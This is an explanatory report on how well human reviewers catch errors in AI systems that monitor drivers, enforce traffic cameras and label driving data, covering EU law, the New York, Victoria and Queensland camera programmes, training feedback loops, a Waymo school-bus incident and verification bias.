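Drivers can contest only the events they know about, and they are more likely to do so when money is at stake. A motorist wrongly ticketed by a New York bus camera receives a notice, but a delivery driver may see only a lower weekly score. One driver in the Vice report said his company had emailed Amazon for the images behind his events and got no reply. A fall in appeals may therefore mean that the camera has improved or that drivers have given up.

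Companies learn almost nothing about missed events from appeals. Driver A in the example above has no reason to report that the camera overlooked her texting. If a company adjusts its system mainly in response to appeals, the system will get better at avoiding false alarms, but the company may not notice that the system is missing more real events.

### When human review counts in law

European law has the most developed rules on this, though they did not cover the drivers in the Vice report, who worked in the United States. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job would qualify, but losing one week's bonus might not. The article allows exceptions, such as when the automated decision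 is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the software suggests. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on that score when deciding. The same reasoning could apply to a driver's risk score if a fleet relies almost entirely on it to award bonuses or dismiss people.

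The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software had linked to suspected fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. Dash-cam reviewers can be in a similar position, although the case didn't involve cameras. A reviewer at the supplier who confirms that a clip shows phone use has decided only what the clip shows, so somebody at the fleet still has to consider properly whether the driver should lose their job.

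A review can meet this legal standard and still miss many errors. The standard covers the reviewer's authority and how seriously she considers the case, but it sets no minimum share of errors she must catch. A manager with full power to overturn an event may still approve a false one because of automation bias.

The EU's Platform Work Directive is more specific and covers people who find work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that these workers gain access to human review of significant decisions and the right to contest decisions about their working conditions. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the training and authority to override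 them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. An ordinary haulage company that puts cameras in its own trucks would normally fall outside these rules.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so by 1 December. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reports that only four countries met the deadline. In countries that missed it, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until a national law is passed. Article 22 already applies throughout the EU.

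The AI Act will apply to ordinary fleets as well as platforms. It classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, which probably includes many driver-scoring systems. Suppliers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers about the system before using it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date for AI used in employment to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

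Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so a camera may still check whether a driver is falling asleep. A camera that rated how angry a driver looked would need a genuine safety reason.

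## What bus and roadside camera programmes show about human review

Public agencies also use cameras and AI to catch bad driving by people who don't work for them. Cameras on New York's buses film cars that block bus lanes. In the Australian states of Victoria and Queensland, roadside cameras photograph people who hold a phone at the wheel or don't wear a seatbelt. Much as in a private fleet, a camera records drivers, AI selects possible offences, a person checks them, and the driver may lose money. But laws and state audits have made public the kinds of figures that dash-cam suppliers rarely publish.

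### How public enforcement differs from a fleet

A fleet reviews clips mostly to decide which drivers to coach, whereas a public programme enforces traffic rules against everyone on the road. But in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, Rose (2025) reports that Charley Territo of Hayden AI, which makes New York's bus cameras, says the aim is to change drivers' behaviour, not to write tickets.

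The two also have opposite defaults. At a fleet that uses Samsara, a detection lowers the driver's score unless someone dismisses it. In the public programmes, a detection leads to no penalty until a person confirms it, so if the agency follows its own procedure, at least one person has approved every wrong fine. Reviewers get every suspected offence, but they normally don't check the images the AI labels "no offence". Flag recall is therefore 100% for false accusations and zero for missed offences, apart from any discarded images that the agency audits separately.

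That approval can carry legal weight. New York's bus-lane law (New York State Senate, *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply with bus lane restrictions*) treats a sworn certificate from a city technician who has inspected the images as prima facie evidence, meaning it counts as proof unless the vehicle's owner rebuts it. An owner who doesn't contest the ticket in time legally admits liability. The penalty is civil, starts at $50 and doesn't go on anyone's driving record, whereas offenders in Victoria also get demerit points.

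Fleets and governments also have different incentives, because a fleet may lose drivers it punishes unfairly, while a government collects money from fines. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) estimates in its audit *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) that the state's phone and seatbelt cameras brought in about 89 million Australian dollars in two years. But Victoria Police bears the cost and risk of the case when someone contests a fine in court, and VAGO regards this as a reason for the police to decide accurately.

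### How New York checks its bus cameras

A camera inside the front of the bus films a car standing in the bus lane, and the system stores the car's number plate and GPS position. Under the rules in NYC DOT's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* (2024), a second bus must then record the same car in the same place at least five minutes later. The gap protects drivers who stop briefly to let a passenger out, which is legal. The camera contractor and technicians at the city's Department of Transportation (DOT) review the recording. If they confirm a violation, the owner receives a notice with a photo and a link to the video.

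In 2022 and 2023, the bus cameras recorded about 501,000 events, and the city issued 229,442 notices, or 46 per 100 events. The city's fixed street cameras recorded 36.1 million events and led to 1.25 million notices, or about 3.5 per 100. The two-bus rule probably explains much of the difference, since it removes many brief, legal stops before a person sees them.

An event that doesn't lead to a fine isn't necessarily an AI mistake. *MTA Rejected Bus Camera Violations* (reports.jehiah.cz) lists the reasons the city's transit agency, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), rejects events. Some vehicles, such as ambulances, are exempt, and some violations are judged valid by reviewers who then can't match the plate to an owner. *The MTA bus routes that slowed down* (Quigley, 2026) reports a marked rise in unreadable plates and describes drivers in the Bronx hiding theirs with towels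 or open boot lids. So the rejection rate can rise because more drivers hide their plates, even if the AI is as accurate as before.

Owners challenged about 31,800 of the bus-camera tickets from 2022 and 2023, and adjudicators found the owner not guilty in 13,127 cases, or 41%. For the fixed cameras, the share was 19%. Reviewers had approved all of these tickets. Some of the verdicts may rest on facts that no reviewer could have known, such as that a thief was driving the car. People with a good case are also more likely to object, so the 41% can't be applied to the tickets that weren't challenged.

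The larger unknown is how many of the 203,136 unchallenged tickets were wrong. If 5% were (an invented figure), that would be about 10,200 more mistakes, nearly as many as the adjudicators found. Some owners may have paid the $50 to avoid the trouble of a challenge.

### The wrong tickets of 2024

In 2024 the MTA extended bus-camera enforcement to double parking and bus stops and added new routes. On two routes, the M79 and the Bx35, the system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of those vehicles were parked legally. Most of the rest received fines during a period when the city should have sent only warnings.

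A reviewer could have seen at least some of the parking errors in the photographs. The system's map left out stretches of the M79 route where the bus lane is interrupted and parking is legal. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the picture on his summons showed his car in front of the line where the bus lane began. To catch this, a reviewer had to look at the road markings as well as the car, and know what the markings meant. If the review screen relied on the same faulty map, the summons would have looked correct.

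Reviewers could not have found the other error by looking at a photograph. New York law requires 60 days of warnings when camera enforcement starts on a route. A reviewer may correctly confirm that a picture from day 40 shows a car blocking the bus lane, but a fine would still be wrong because the warning period has not ended. To notice this, the reviewer has to know when enforcement began on that route. That date was easy to get wrong for the Bx35, which had carried bus-lane cameras since at least 2023. A simple computer check that blocks fines before day 61 would prevent this error better than a person could, provided that someone has entered the right start date.

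The MTA blamed "programming kinks" in the map of the kerb and in the timing of the warnings. Territo called the problem a configuration issue that "had nothing to do with the AI". He may well be right that the software recognised the cars correctly, but drivers were still wrongly fined. A confidence threshold wouldn't have flagged these tickets, because a model can be highly confident that it sees a parked car, and correct, while the map is wrong. The two-bus rule wouldn't have helped either if both buses used the same map.

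Errors of this kind pile up in the same place, which can make them easier to find. A supervisor who counts tickets by location might notice hundreds on the same few blocks, even though a reviewer who sees one legally parked car at a time may approve each ticket. The warning period exists partly to expose such faults before anyone has to pay, but the system also had its timing wrong, so the faulty map produced fines straight away.

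The problem came to public attention through George Han, a doctor who received about a dozen tickets for legal parking, rather than through the city's human review. Han first tried to fight the tickets in court, which Rose reports "wasn't working very well". He then went public, a local television station took up the story, and letters of apology followed. The MTA says it has voided or is voiding the mistaken tickets and is refunding payments.

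DOT says a person reviews every violation from the city's automated cameras, but it declined to say how many reviewers it has or explain how they missed hundreds of wrong tickets for legally parked cars. The city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together issue more than 40,000 violations a day. If each review took 30 seconds, which is only a guess, checking them all would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Without the actual staffing and review times, nobody outside the agency can tell whether reviewers had time to study the road markings. Nor can outsiders calculate the share of wrong tickets reviewers caught, because the city hasn't published how many they stopped on these routes.

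The programme has kept growing and now covers 76 routes, according to the MTA. In a more recent dispute in Los Angeles, a couple accused of parking in a bus lane are contesting the ticket with their own dash-cam video, which they say shows them turning into a garage (Silva 2026, *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*). This is only their account, but a few seconds of enforcement footage could plausibly make a turning car look parked, even to an honest reviewer.

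### Victoria's double check

Victoria's cameras stand on trailers by the road and photograph every passing vehicle. Between July 2023 and September 2025 they photographed 31.4 million. Image-recognition software run by the contractor, Jenoptik, looks for phones and unfastened seatbelts and discards the images in which it finds neither. The rest go through several checks:

1. One Jenoptik employee looks at the image and rejects it if there is no offence.
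2. A team leader checks the whole camera session, for example whether the trailer stood in the right place.
3. Two employees verify the image independently, and both must agree on the outcome. If they disagree, a team leader decides.
4. Victoria Police receives the likely offences, along with cases that Jenoptik's staff couldn't settle, and decides whether to issue a fine.

The session check is meant to catch errors that a photograph can't show. New York might have avoided most of its wrong tickets if someone had checked each route's map and start date in a similar way.

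Of every 1,000 vehicles photographed, 147 went to human review, 7 went to the police, and 6 led to a fine. If we take the fines as the true offences, these counts give the prevalence of offences at each stage.

| Stage | Images per 1,000 vehicles | Share that led to a fine |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles photographed | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| First human review | 147 | 4% |
| Police | 7 | 86% |

The software raises prevalence about sevenfold, and Jenoptik's staff then raise it about twentyfold. The 86% could be anywhere from 80% to 92% because VAGO rounded the counts. The 4% is probably a little low because it leaves out offences that reviewers missed. If they missed 30% of the offences in their queue, the true prevalence there would be about 6%.

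The first reviewer sees roughly 24 innocent images for every one that ends in a fine. When hazards were about this rare in the dash-cam experiments, drivers missed between a quarter and two-fifths of them. The reviewer's task may be much easier, since she is trained and can study still photographs at leisure. But she can end a case on her own. If she overlooks a phone, the two independent reviewers never see the image. The double check therefore protects drivers from false accusations but cannot catch offences that the software or the first reviewer missed.

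This is a defensible choice for a programme that issues fines. Jenoptik's staff may reject an image if they aren't sure what it shows, and the company gave VAGO a picture of a wallet as an example of something that looks like a phone. The two reviewers are independent of each other but not of the AI, because they presumably know that the software and a colleague have already selected the image.

VAGO concluded that the verification process "is working as intended" and that the way police make decisions reduces the risk of wrong fines. It also praised the meetings at which Jenoptik and the police review doubtful images to improve the procedure. This is the most favourable independent finding on human review in any of the three programmes, but it concerns how the process works and doesn't include an error rate.

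Some of the relevant data is weaker. The state's justice department measures Jenoptik against 21 performance targets, eight of which concern how accurately the cameras, the AI and the human reviewers work. It checks some targets by sampling, but for others it accepted Jenoptik's own figures without verifying them. The department also approved a change to the AI in March 2024, which Jenoptik tried on two cameras, but no records show what happened after May. The department couldn't be certain which version was running until it approved a new one in December 2025. The average of 147 per 1,000 may therefore combine results from different flag rules.

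This also affects what the cameras can show about drivers. A government website reports that the share of road users breaking these rules fell from 0.69% in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.47% in the third quarter of 2025. That figure probably comes from the cameras' own detections, so it could also fall if the software or the reviewers began to miss more offences. In surveys, the share of people who admitted using a phone while driving was 52% in both 2022 and 2024, and improper seatbelt use by drivers rose slightly.

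### Queensland's weekly audits

Queensland's system works similarly, with nine portable devices and cameras over 12 fixed lanes. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the AI made 208.4 million assessments in 2024. The private company that runs the system reviewed 2.7 million of them and referred 137,000 possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, which issued about 114,000 fines, including some that it later withdrew.

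The AI removed 98.7% of the assessments. The company's reviewers rejected about 95% of what was left, and the revenue office, where two people review each case, rejected 17% of the rest. The AI can assess one photograph for both phone use and seatbelts, so one vehicle can account for more than one assessment.

Every week, Queensland's transport department audits whether the AI's results match human assessments. Tony Guerrero, an audit director, told a parliamentary hearing that the results are also used to train the model (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). This checking is more regular than what New York or Victoria describes, but its value depends on which images the department picks. If it samples only images the AI flagged, it learns how often the AI flags innocent drivers, which the company's reviewers would reveal anyway. To learn about missed offences, it would also have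 to sample discarded images, and the published description doesn't make clear whether it does. Automation bias could also affect the audit if the auditors see the AI's answer first.

However, the auditors found that the department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required for a year, or checked whether its oversight of the programme met that policy. The department had assessed privacy risks, and the delay was partly because the cameras were in use before the policy began. The Queensland Audit Office counted human review among the existing controls, but said that the department still needed to assess how complete and effective its controls were. Its report therefore confirms that people review the images, but does not establish how well they do it.

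In Queensland, too, all the reviewers could be right that a seatbelt was unfastened and the fine could still be unjustified, because a photograph cannot show that someone has a medical reason for not wearing one. James Lister, the chair of the parliamentary committee, described constituents with such a reason who had for years kept a doctor's letter in the glove box to show to any police officer who stopped them. After the cameras arrived, they received fines, and it appeared that the letter was no longer enough without a new, certified form.

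### What the counts leave out

| | New York buses, 2022–23 | Victoria, July 2023–September 2025 | Queensland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the AI | Not published | 31.4 million vehicles | 208.4 million assessments |
| Sent to human review | 501,000 | 4.6 million | 2.7 million |
| Sent on to police or revenue office | No separate stage reported | About 220,000 | 137,000 |
| Fines | 229,000 | 188,000 | 114,000 |
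| Fines per 100 items sent to human review | 46 | 4 | 4 |

In both Australian programmes, about 4% of the events that first reviewers see end in a fine, and the public body at the end of the process approves around 85% of what it receives. In New York, nearly half the events that reviewers see lead to a fine. Those reviewers should be less prone to the low-prevalence effect, but they have more reason to assume that the next event is a real violation.

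The AI stages are much less alike. Victoria's software sends 14.7% of vehicles to a person, and Queensland's sends 1.3% of assessments. Queensland's AI would match Victoria's rate only if it made about 11 assessments per vehicle and never flagged the same vehicle twice, so its filter is almost certainly stricter. A stricter filter saves a great deal of work but may discard more offences. The published figures can't confirm whether it does, because Queensland's low number of fines per assessment could mean that its drivers behave well, that they know where the fixed cameras are, or that the AI misses many offences.

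Counts of vehicles photographed, images reviewed and fines issued reveal little about how many errors a programme makes. Suppose two programmes each photograph 1,000,000 vehicles, send 50,000 images to reviewers and issue 5,000 fines. In the first, the AI discards 500 real offences and 50 of the fines are wrong. In the second, the AI discards 5,000 real offences and 500 of the fines are wrong. If few of the wrongly fined drivers object, the two programmes could publish identical figures.

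The counts show how many flagged cases people reject, and in Australia the number is very large. Reviewers in Victoria and Queensland clearly don't approve everything, as a person with severe automation bias would. But rejecting 95% of a queue is easy if most of the images plainly show no offence, so the high rejection rate doesn't show how reviewers handle the few hard cases, such as a wallet that looks like a phone.

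Reviewers could estimate how many offences the software missed by checking a random sample of the images it discarded. In Victoria, it discarded about 26.8 million. If only one in 1,000 of those showed an offence, the software would have missed 26,800, or about one for every seven fines. Finding wrong fines that nobody challenged would require rechecking a random sample of approved cases. Both checks are possible only if the images have not been deleted.

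### When the law deletes the evidence

Victoria's regulations require the agencies to delete an image within 24 hours if the AI rejects it and within 30 days if a person rejects it later. They may keep images for up to six months if they need them for monitoring. The privacy case for deleting images quickly is strong, because the cameras photograph the inside of people's cars and 994 of every 1,000 vehicles they photograph don't lead to a fine.

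Reviewers, however, can find the AI's missed offences only in the discarded images. The department has to choose its sample within a day, before anyone has a reason to suspect a problem. If police discover in December that the software misses phones held in the left hand, nobody can count the cases it missed in March. The six-month limit also prevents the department from keeping a permanent set of real images for comparing this year's software with next year's.

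The department faced this conflict in 2025, when it held some images for longer than six months while assessing the AI's accuracy. Its written procedure also allowed it to keep images indefinitely if it used them to improve the AI. VAGO found that both the retention and the procedure breached the regulations. The department said it had kept the images to answer a request from another VAGO audit, but VAGO found no evidence that it had considered the deletion rule when responding. The department has since deleted the images. Jenoptik had also been archiving images for seven years in its backups, and stopped doing so in February 2026.

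New York's law lets the city keep images longer when a ticket was issued. The city must destroy them one year after the notice or when the case is finally resolved, whichever is later, so it could recheck a random sample of last month's approvals, including tickets that nobody challenged. The law also bars the transit agency, the MTA, from looking at the images. The MTA therefore has to rely on the city or the contractor to find out whether the tickets are right, even though it runs the cameras and answers for them in public.

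An agency can track the AI's error rate for years without keeping the images. Each day it would draw a random sample, have people judge the images without seeing the AI's answer, and store only the judgements, the date, the site and the software version. It couldn't settle a later dispute about what an image showed, so a second person would have to check the doubtful ones before the deadline for deleting them.

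## What happens after a reviewer approves an error

A reviewer who approves a wrong bus-lane ticket causes one driver to be fined unfairly. If she approves a wrong road label, the developer may train the next model on it or use it to decide whether that model is good enough. People also answer questions for driverless cars on the road, where a mistake takes effect within seconds.

### How a model can learn its own mistake

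Take a developer whose rules put people on e-scooters in the class "cyclist", but whose labelling model tends to call them "pedestrian". The flag rule sends every label that scores under 0.8 to a reviewer. The mistake can then feed itself:

1. The model labels an e-scooter rider "pedestrian" with a score of 0.6, and the flag rule sends the label to a reviewer.
2. The reviewer approves it, perhaps because she anchored on the word "pedestrian" or doesn't know the rule about e-scooters.
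3. The developer trains the next version on the approved label. For a class label, the loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the score the model gives to the approved class. The loss is 0.51 at a score of 0.6 and 0.11 at 0.9, so training pushes the score for "pedestrian" up.
4. The new version labels similar riders "pedestrian" with a score of 0.9, and the flag rule lets them through.
5. Those labels enter the training set without review, and the version after that learns from them too.

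From the developer's side this looks like progress, because the model is more confident and reviewers have fewer labels to check.

Whether this happens depends on how often reviewers correct this particular mistake, so one careless approval won't normally be enough. A simplified calculation shows the limits. Suppose that the model can't distinguish one e-scooter rider from another, that the developer trains each version only on the latest batch, and that the new model's scores match the proportions of labels in that batch. The first version labels every rider "pedestrian" with a score of 0.6, so reviewers see them all.

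| Share of riders that reviewers correct | Next version's label | Score | Sent to a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Cyclist (right) | 0.7 | Yes |
| 40% | Pedestrian (wrong) | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10% | Pedestrian (wrong) | 0.9 | No |

If reviewers correct more than half of the riders, retraining fixes the mistake. If they correct between 20% and 50%, the model stays wrong, but the mistake stays in the queue and reviewers can still correct it. Below 20%, the mistake drops out of the queue and the next batch contains no corrections. Real training sets also keep older labels, which slows these changes. But neural networks often give higher scores than their accuracy justifies, so a mistake might leave the queue sooner than the table suggests.

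A company that measures only its reviewers' average catch rate could get a good result and still have one kind of error that they nearly always approve. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught most wrong digits but missed most of the errors they could spot only by knowing a rule.

The loop is shorter for a missed object. If a reviewer approves an image with an unlabelled pedestrian in it, training treats that part of the image as background. When the next version of the detector proposes a box there, training counts the box as a false alarm and lowers its score. A pedestrian who used to score 0.3, high enough for an error finder to pick up, may then fall below the minimum score, and the detector's software deletes the box.

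### Has anyone seen the loop happen?

The closest evidence comes from self-training, in which a detector learns from its own confident predictions and nobody checks them, as in the loop above with a catch rate of zero. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) reports such tests on the driving dataset BDD, in which the detector kept only labels that scored above 0.8. It labelled trucks, buses and motorcycles poorly when it started to label for itself, and its labels for these rare classes got worse as training continued.

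Performance often rose at first and then fell. It fell over time even when the detector started with labels from a stronger, separate model and only later switched to its own. The paper attributes this to the detector confusing rare classes with one another and then training on the confusion. This is plausible but not quite proved, because the supporting analysis compares the number of confident labels with the real number of objects in each class and doesn't follow individual mistakes from one round to the next.

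Relying on confident labels can cause problems even when the labels are correct. *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) describes a "simple-label bias", in which a detector trained on its own labels drifts towards easy examples. In one test, which adapted a detector from photographs to comics, updating the labels during training improved them, but the detector scored 46.1%, compared with 46.5% without the updates. Comics are very different from traffic, but a fleet's automatic labels could plausibly drift in the same way towards nearby cars in daylight and include few half-hidden cyclists.

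*Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) warns that merged objects and missing parts can also get worse when a model's predictions become its training targets. Its remedy is to use how things move in the video as a check that doesn't depend on the model's proposals. A human reviewer can also provide an independent check, but only to the extent that she doesn't simply follow the pre-label.

No published study appears to have observed the full loop in a driving fleet, in which a reviewer approves a mistake, the model repeats it with more confidence, and the repeat escapes review. The loop is an inference from separate findings: people approve wrong pre-labels, Xiaomi retrains its labelling model on labels that people have confirmed, and detectors that train on their own labels can get worse. Xiaomi's spot checks of unflagged labels could break the loop by giving a person another chance to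 catch confident mistakes. To find out whether the loop occurs, a developer would have to follow one kind of mistake through several versions of its model, recording the mistake's score and how often reviewers approved it.

### Random and systematic errors

A larger dataset can reduce the effect of random label errors, but not of errors that all go in the same direction. If annotators place boxes 0.5 metres too far forward or too far back at random, the average of 100 such errors will typically be about 5 centimetres from zero, and a model trained on all the labels can learn roughly the right position. If the annotators always place the boxes 0.5 metres too far forward, the average error is still 0.5 metres after a million labels, and more data only trains the model to predict the wrong position more consistently.

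Random errors only partly average out. If a random 20% of e-scooter riders have the wrong class, a model can still learn that e-scooter riders are usually labeled "cyclist", but it will be less confident than it should be. For a rare object, there may be too few examples for the errors to average out.

Errors that reviewers miss in pre-labels will tend to be systematic, because one model proposed all the labels. Many experiments, however, add errors artificially. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) cites studies that removed a percentage of the training boxes, distorted boxes or changed their classes. The paper itself examines a more realistic error, in which the recording car misjudges its position or heading and so puts the map labels in the wrong place. A heading error of one degree shifts lane lines and everything else labelled 50 metres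 ahead of the car by almost 90 centimetres in the same direction.

*Why Superior Annotations Are Critical for Safer Autonomous Vehicles*, by the labelling company Kognic, tested whether real carelessness is random. Two professional workforces drew boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians in the same 3,000 driving images, but only one had been trained in the company's guidelines. The untrained group drew 44,311 boxes, about a fifth fewer than the trained group's 55,930. Most of the differences involved small, distant objects. In one highway scene, the groups differed by 91 objects, mostly because the untrained group had skipped an entire car park.

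Kognic then trained the same type of detector on each set and ran both on new images. The detector that learned from the untrained group's labels drew 14% fewer boxes and, like that group, found fewer small objects. It also drew boxes around partly visible objects the way that group had.

Kognic sells careful labelling, so it had an interest in this result. It also inferred from the pattern of the errors that more data wouldn't help, but didn't test this by training on increasing amounts of the worse data. The errors came from people working without pre-labels, but a detector that learns to ignore car parks because people ignored them would presumably learn the same thing from a model's omissions. RT-DETR's results on KITTI's "don't care" regions suggest this, as do the scanned documents, where models learned regular label errors with confidence.

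There is less evidence on misclassified boxes. The best example from driving is the decline on trucks, buses and motorcycles, but no person had approved those labels.

### When the test labels are wrong

A wrong training label may make a model worse, and a wrong test label can stop the developer from noticing. For example, a test image might show ten pedestrians, one of them unlabeled. If detector A finds all ten and detector B finds only the nine with labels, the test counts A's tenth detection as a false alarm and scores B higher.

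| | Precision in the test | Recall in the test | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detector B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Detector A's tenth detection counts as a false alarm, so the developer would pick B, the worse detector. Training on labels that leave out the same sort of pedestrian is also likely to produce a detector like B. Penquitt and colleagues say Grounding DINO probably did better on the fuller KITTI labels because correct detections no longer counted as false alarms.

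Kognic's experiment shows that test labels can hide an error they share with the training labels. When the company tested each detector on held-back images labelled by the same workforce that had labelled its training data, average precision was almost equal, at 39.4 for the trained group's detector and 39.3 for the untrained group's. On a separate set of carefully labelled images, the scores were 40.0 and 37.9. A developer who had only the untrained group's labels would have seen the 39.3 and had no reason to suspect a problem with small objects.

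Misplaced boxes can also distort a test, and some of them look correct. A rotating lidar typically takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, but the label should give each object's position at one instant. If the laser hits a car on a highway, moving at 30 metres per second, 30 milliseconds after that instant, the points show the car 0.9 metres too far ahead. An annotator who fits a box tightly around those points will put it in the wrong place.

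Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues looked for this error in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one (*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They estimated how each object was moving, worked out where the lidar points would have been at the right instant, and moved the boxes to fit. The original boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, as expected if timing was the cause. Nearby objects were affected as much as distant ones.

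A reviewer would be unlikely to catch these errors by eye, because the wrong box fits the visible points and the corrected one can look misplaced. A conscientious reviewer might even change a right label to a wrong one. For a car 4.5 metres long, a shift of 0.9 metres reduces the IoU to 67%, so a detector that placed its box exactly right would fail any test that requires 70%.

To see how much these errors could matter, Justo Miro and colleagues treated Argoverse 2's test labels as correct, then shifted them at random by amounts similar to the errors they had found. With the detector unchanged, the average precision of VoxelNeXt, an existing model, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. That drop is larger than its original 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector, FSD.

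This doesn't show that the two detectors would swap ranks, because the researchers didn't score FSD on the shifted labels. They also estimated the errors from the ten Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest traffic, so the errors in the whole dataset are probably smaller. But testing with random shifts may underestimate the harm from consistent errors. If the training and test boxes are both too far forward, a detector can learn the shift, score well, and still misplace fast cars on a real road. The researchers left retraining on corrected labels for future work, so the effect on actual driving is unknown.

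### A wrong answer to a car in traffic

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

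A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

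The agent was giving remote assistance to a car in traffic, not labelling data, and nothing in the NTSB report connects the answer to a training set. The case is relevant because the decision was similar in structure to the review of a flagged label. The software was uncertain, so it took the safe action and referred the decision to a person, which means the right case was selected for review. The person's wrong answer then replaced the safe default with an unsafe action. The car acted on that answer before anyone corrected it, whereas a wrong training label can sit in a dataset for months, during which somebody may find it.

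The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 3 March 2026, doesn't explain why the agent erred, and the agency had not yet determined the probable cause. A passing car might have hidden the lights, the video might have been delayed or unclear, or the agent might have misread the question. It also isn't clear whether the agent saw a suggested answer. So it would be wrong to cite the case as an example of automation bias or the low-prevalence effect.

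The incident is also easy to confuse with an earlier fault in Waymo's software. Waymo reported that fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release from August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on to clear the road, because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, about two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

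The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether that update was adequate, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them, so the new inquiry doesn't explain the agent's answer either.

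In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, also warned against trying to anticipate the agency's analysis of the root cause. No final report appears to have come out by early December 2026.

There is also no public error rate for comparison. US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and other self-driving companies how often their remote staff step in, and every company refused to tell him, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate is closer to one wrong answer in a hundred, which would be alarming, or one in ten million, which might be better than most drivers manage.

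## Measuring the errors that review misses

A company's review records show how many flagged outputs reviewers corrected, but not how many of the outputs the company accepted without a check were wrong. To estimate that, the company needs an audit sample, which is a set of outputs drawn at random, flagged or not, and checked carefully.

### Verification bias

Researchers who study medical tests call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors follow up positive results more often than negative ones, which makes the test seem to miss fewer cases than it does. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which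 finds cancer in 5.

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, and those 40 represent 400 patients, so about 50 of the 400 probably have cancer. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the patients with abnormal scans probably have cancer. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The scan corresponds to a flag rule, and the share of cancers it detects corresponds to flag recall. A company that never checks unflagged outputs knows even less than these doctors, because it has no record of any error outside the queue. Its flag recall therefore appears to be 100%, however poor the rule is.

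The same gap exists in *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026), a public collection of dash-cam video from YouTube. Its 107,407 stretches of ordinary city driving were each meant to be free of cuts. Software flagged 52,838 sudden changes in the picture, and a reviewer who checked 7,347 of them found that 2,481, or 34%, were real cuts. This measures the software's precision on the flags she checked, but not how many cuts it missed, because she watched only the two seconds before and after each flagged moment. Alam and colleagues warn that the software can miss fades and cuts between similar scenes.

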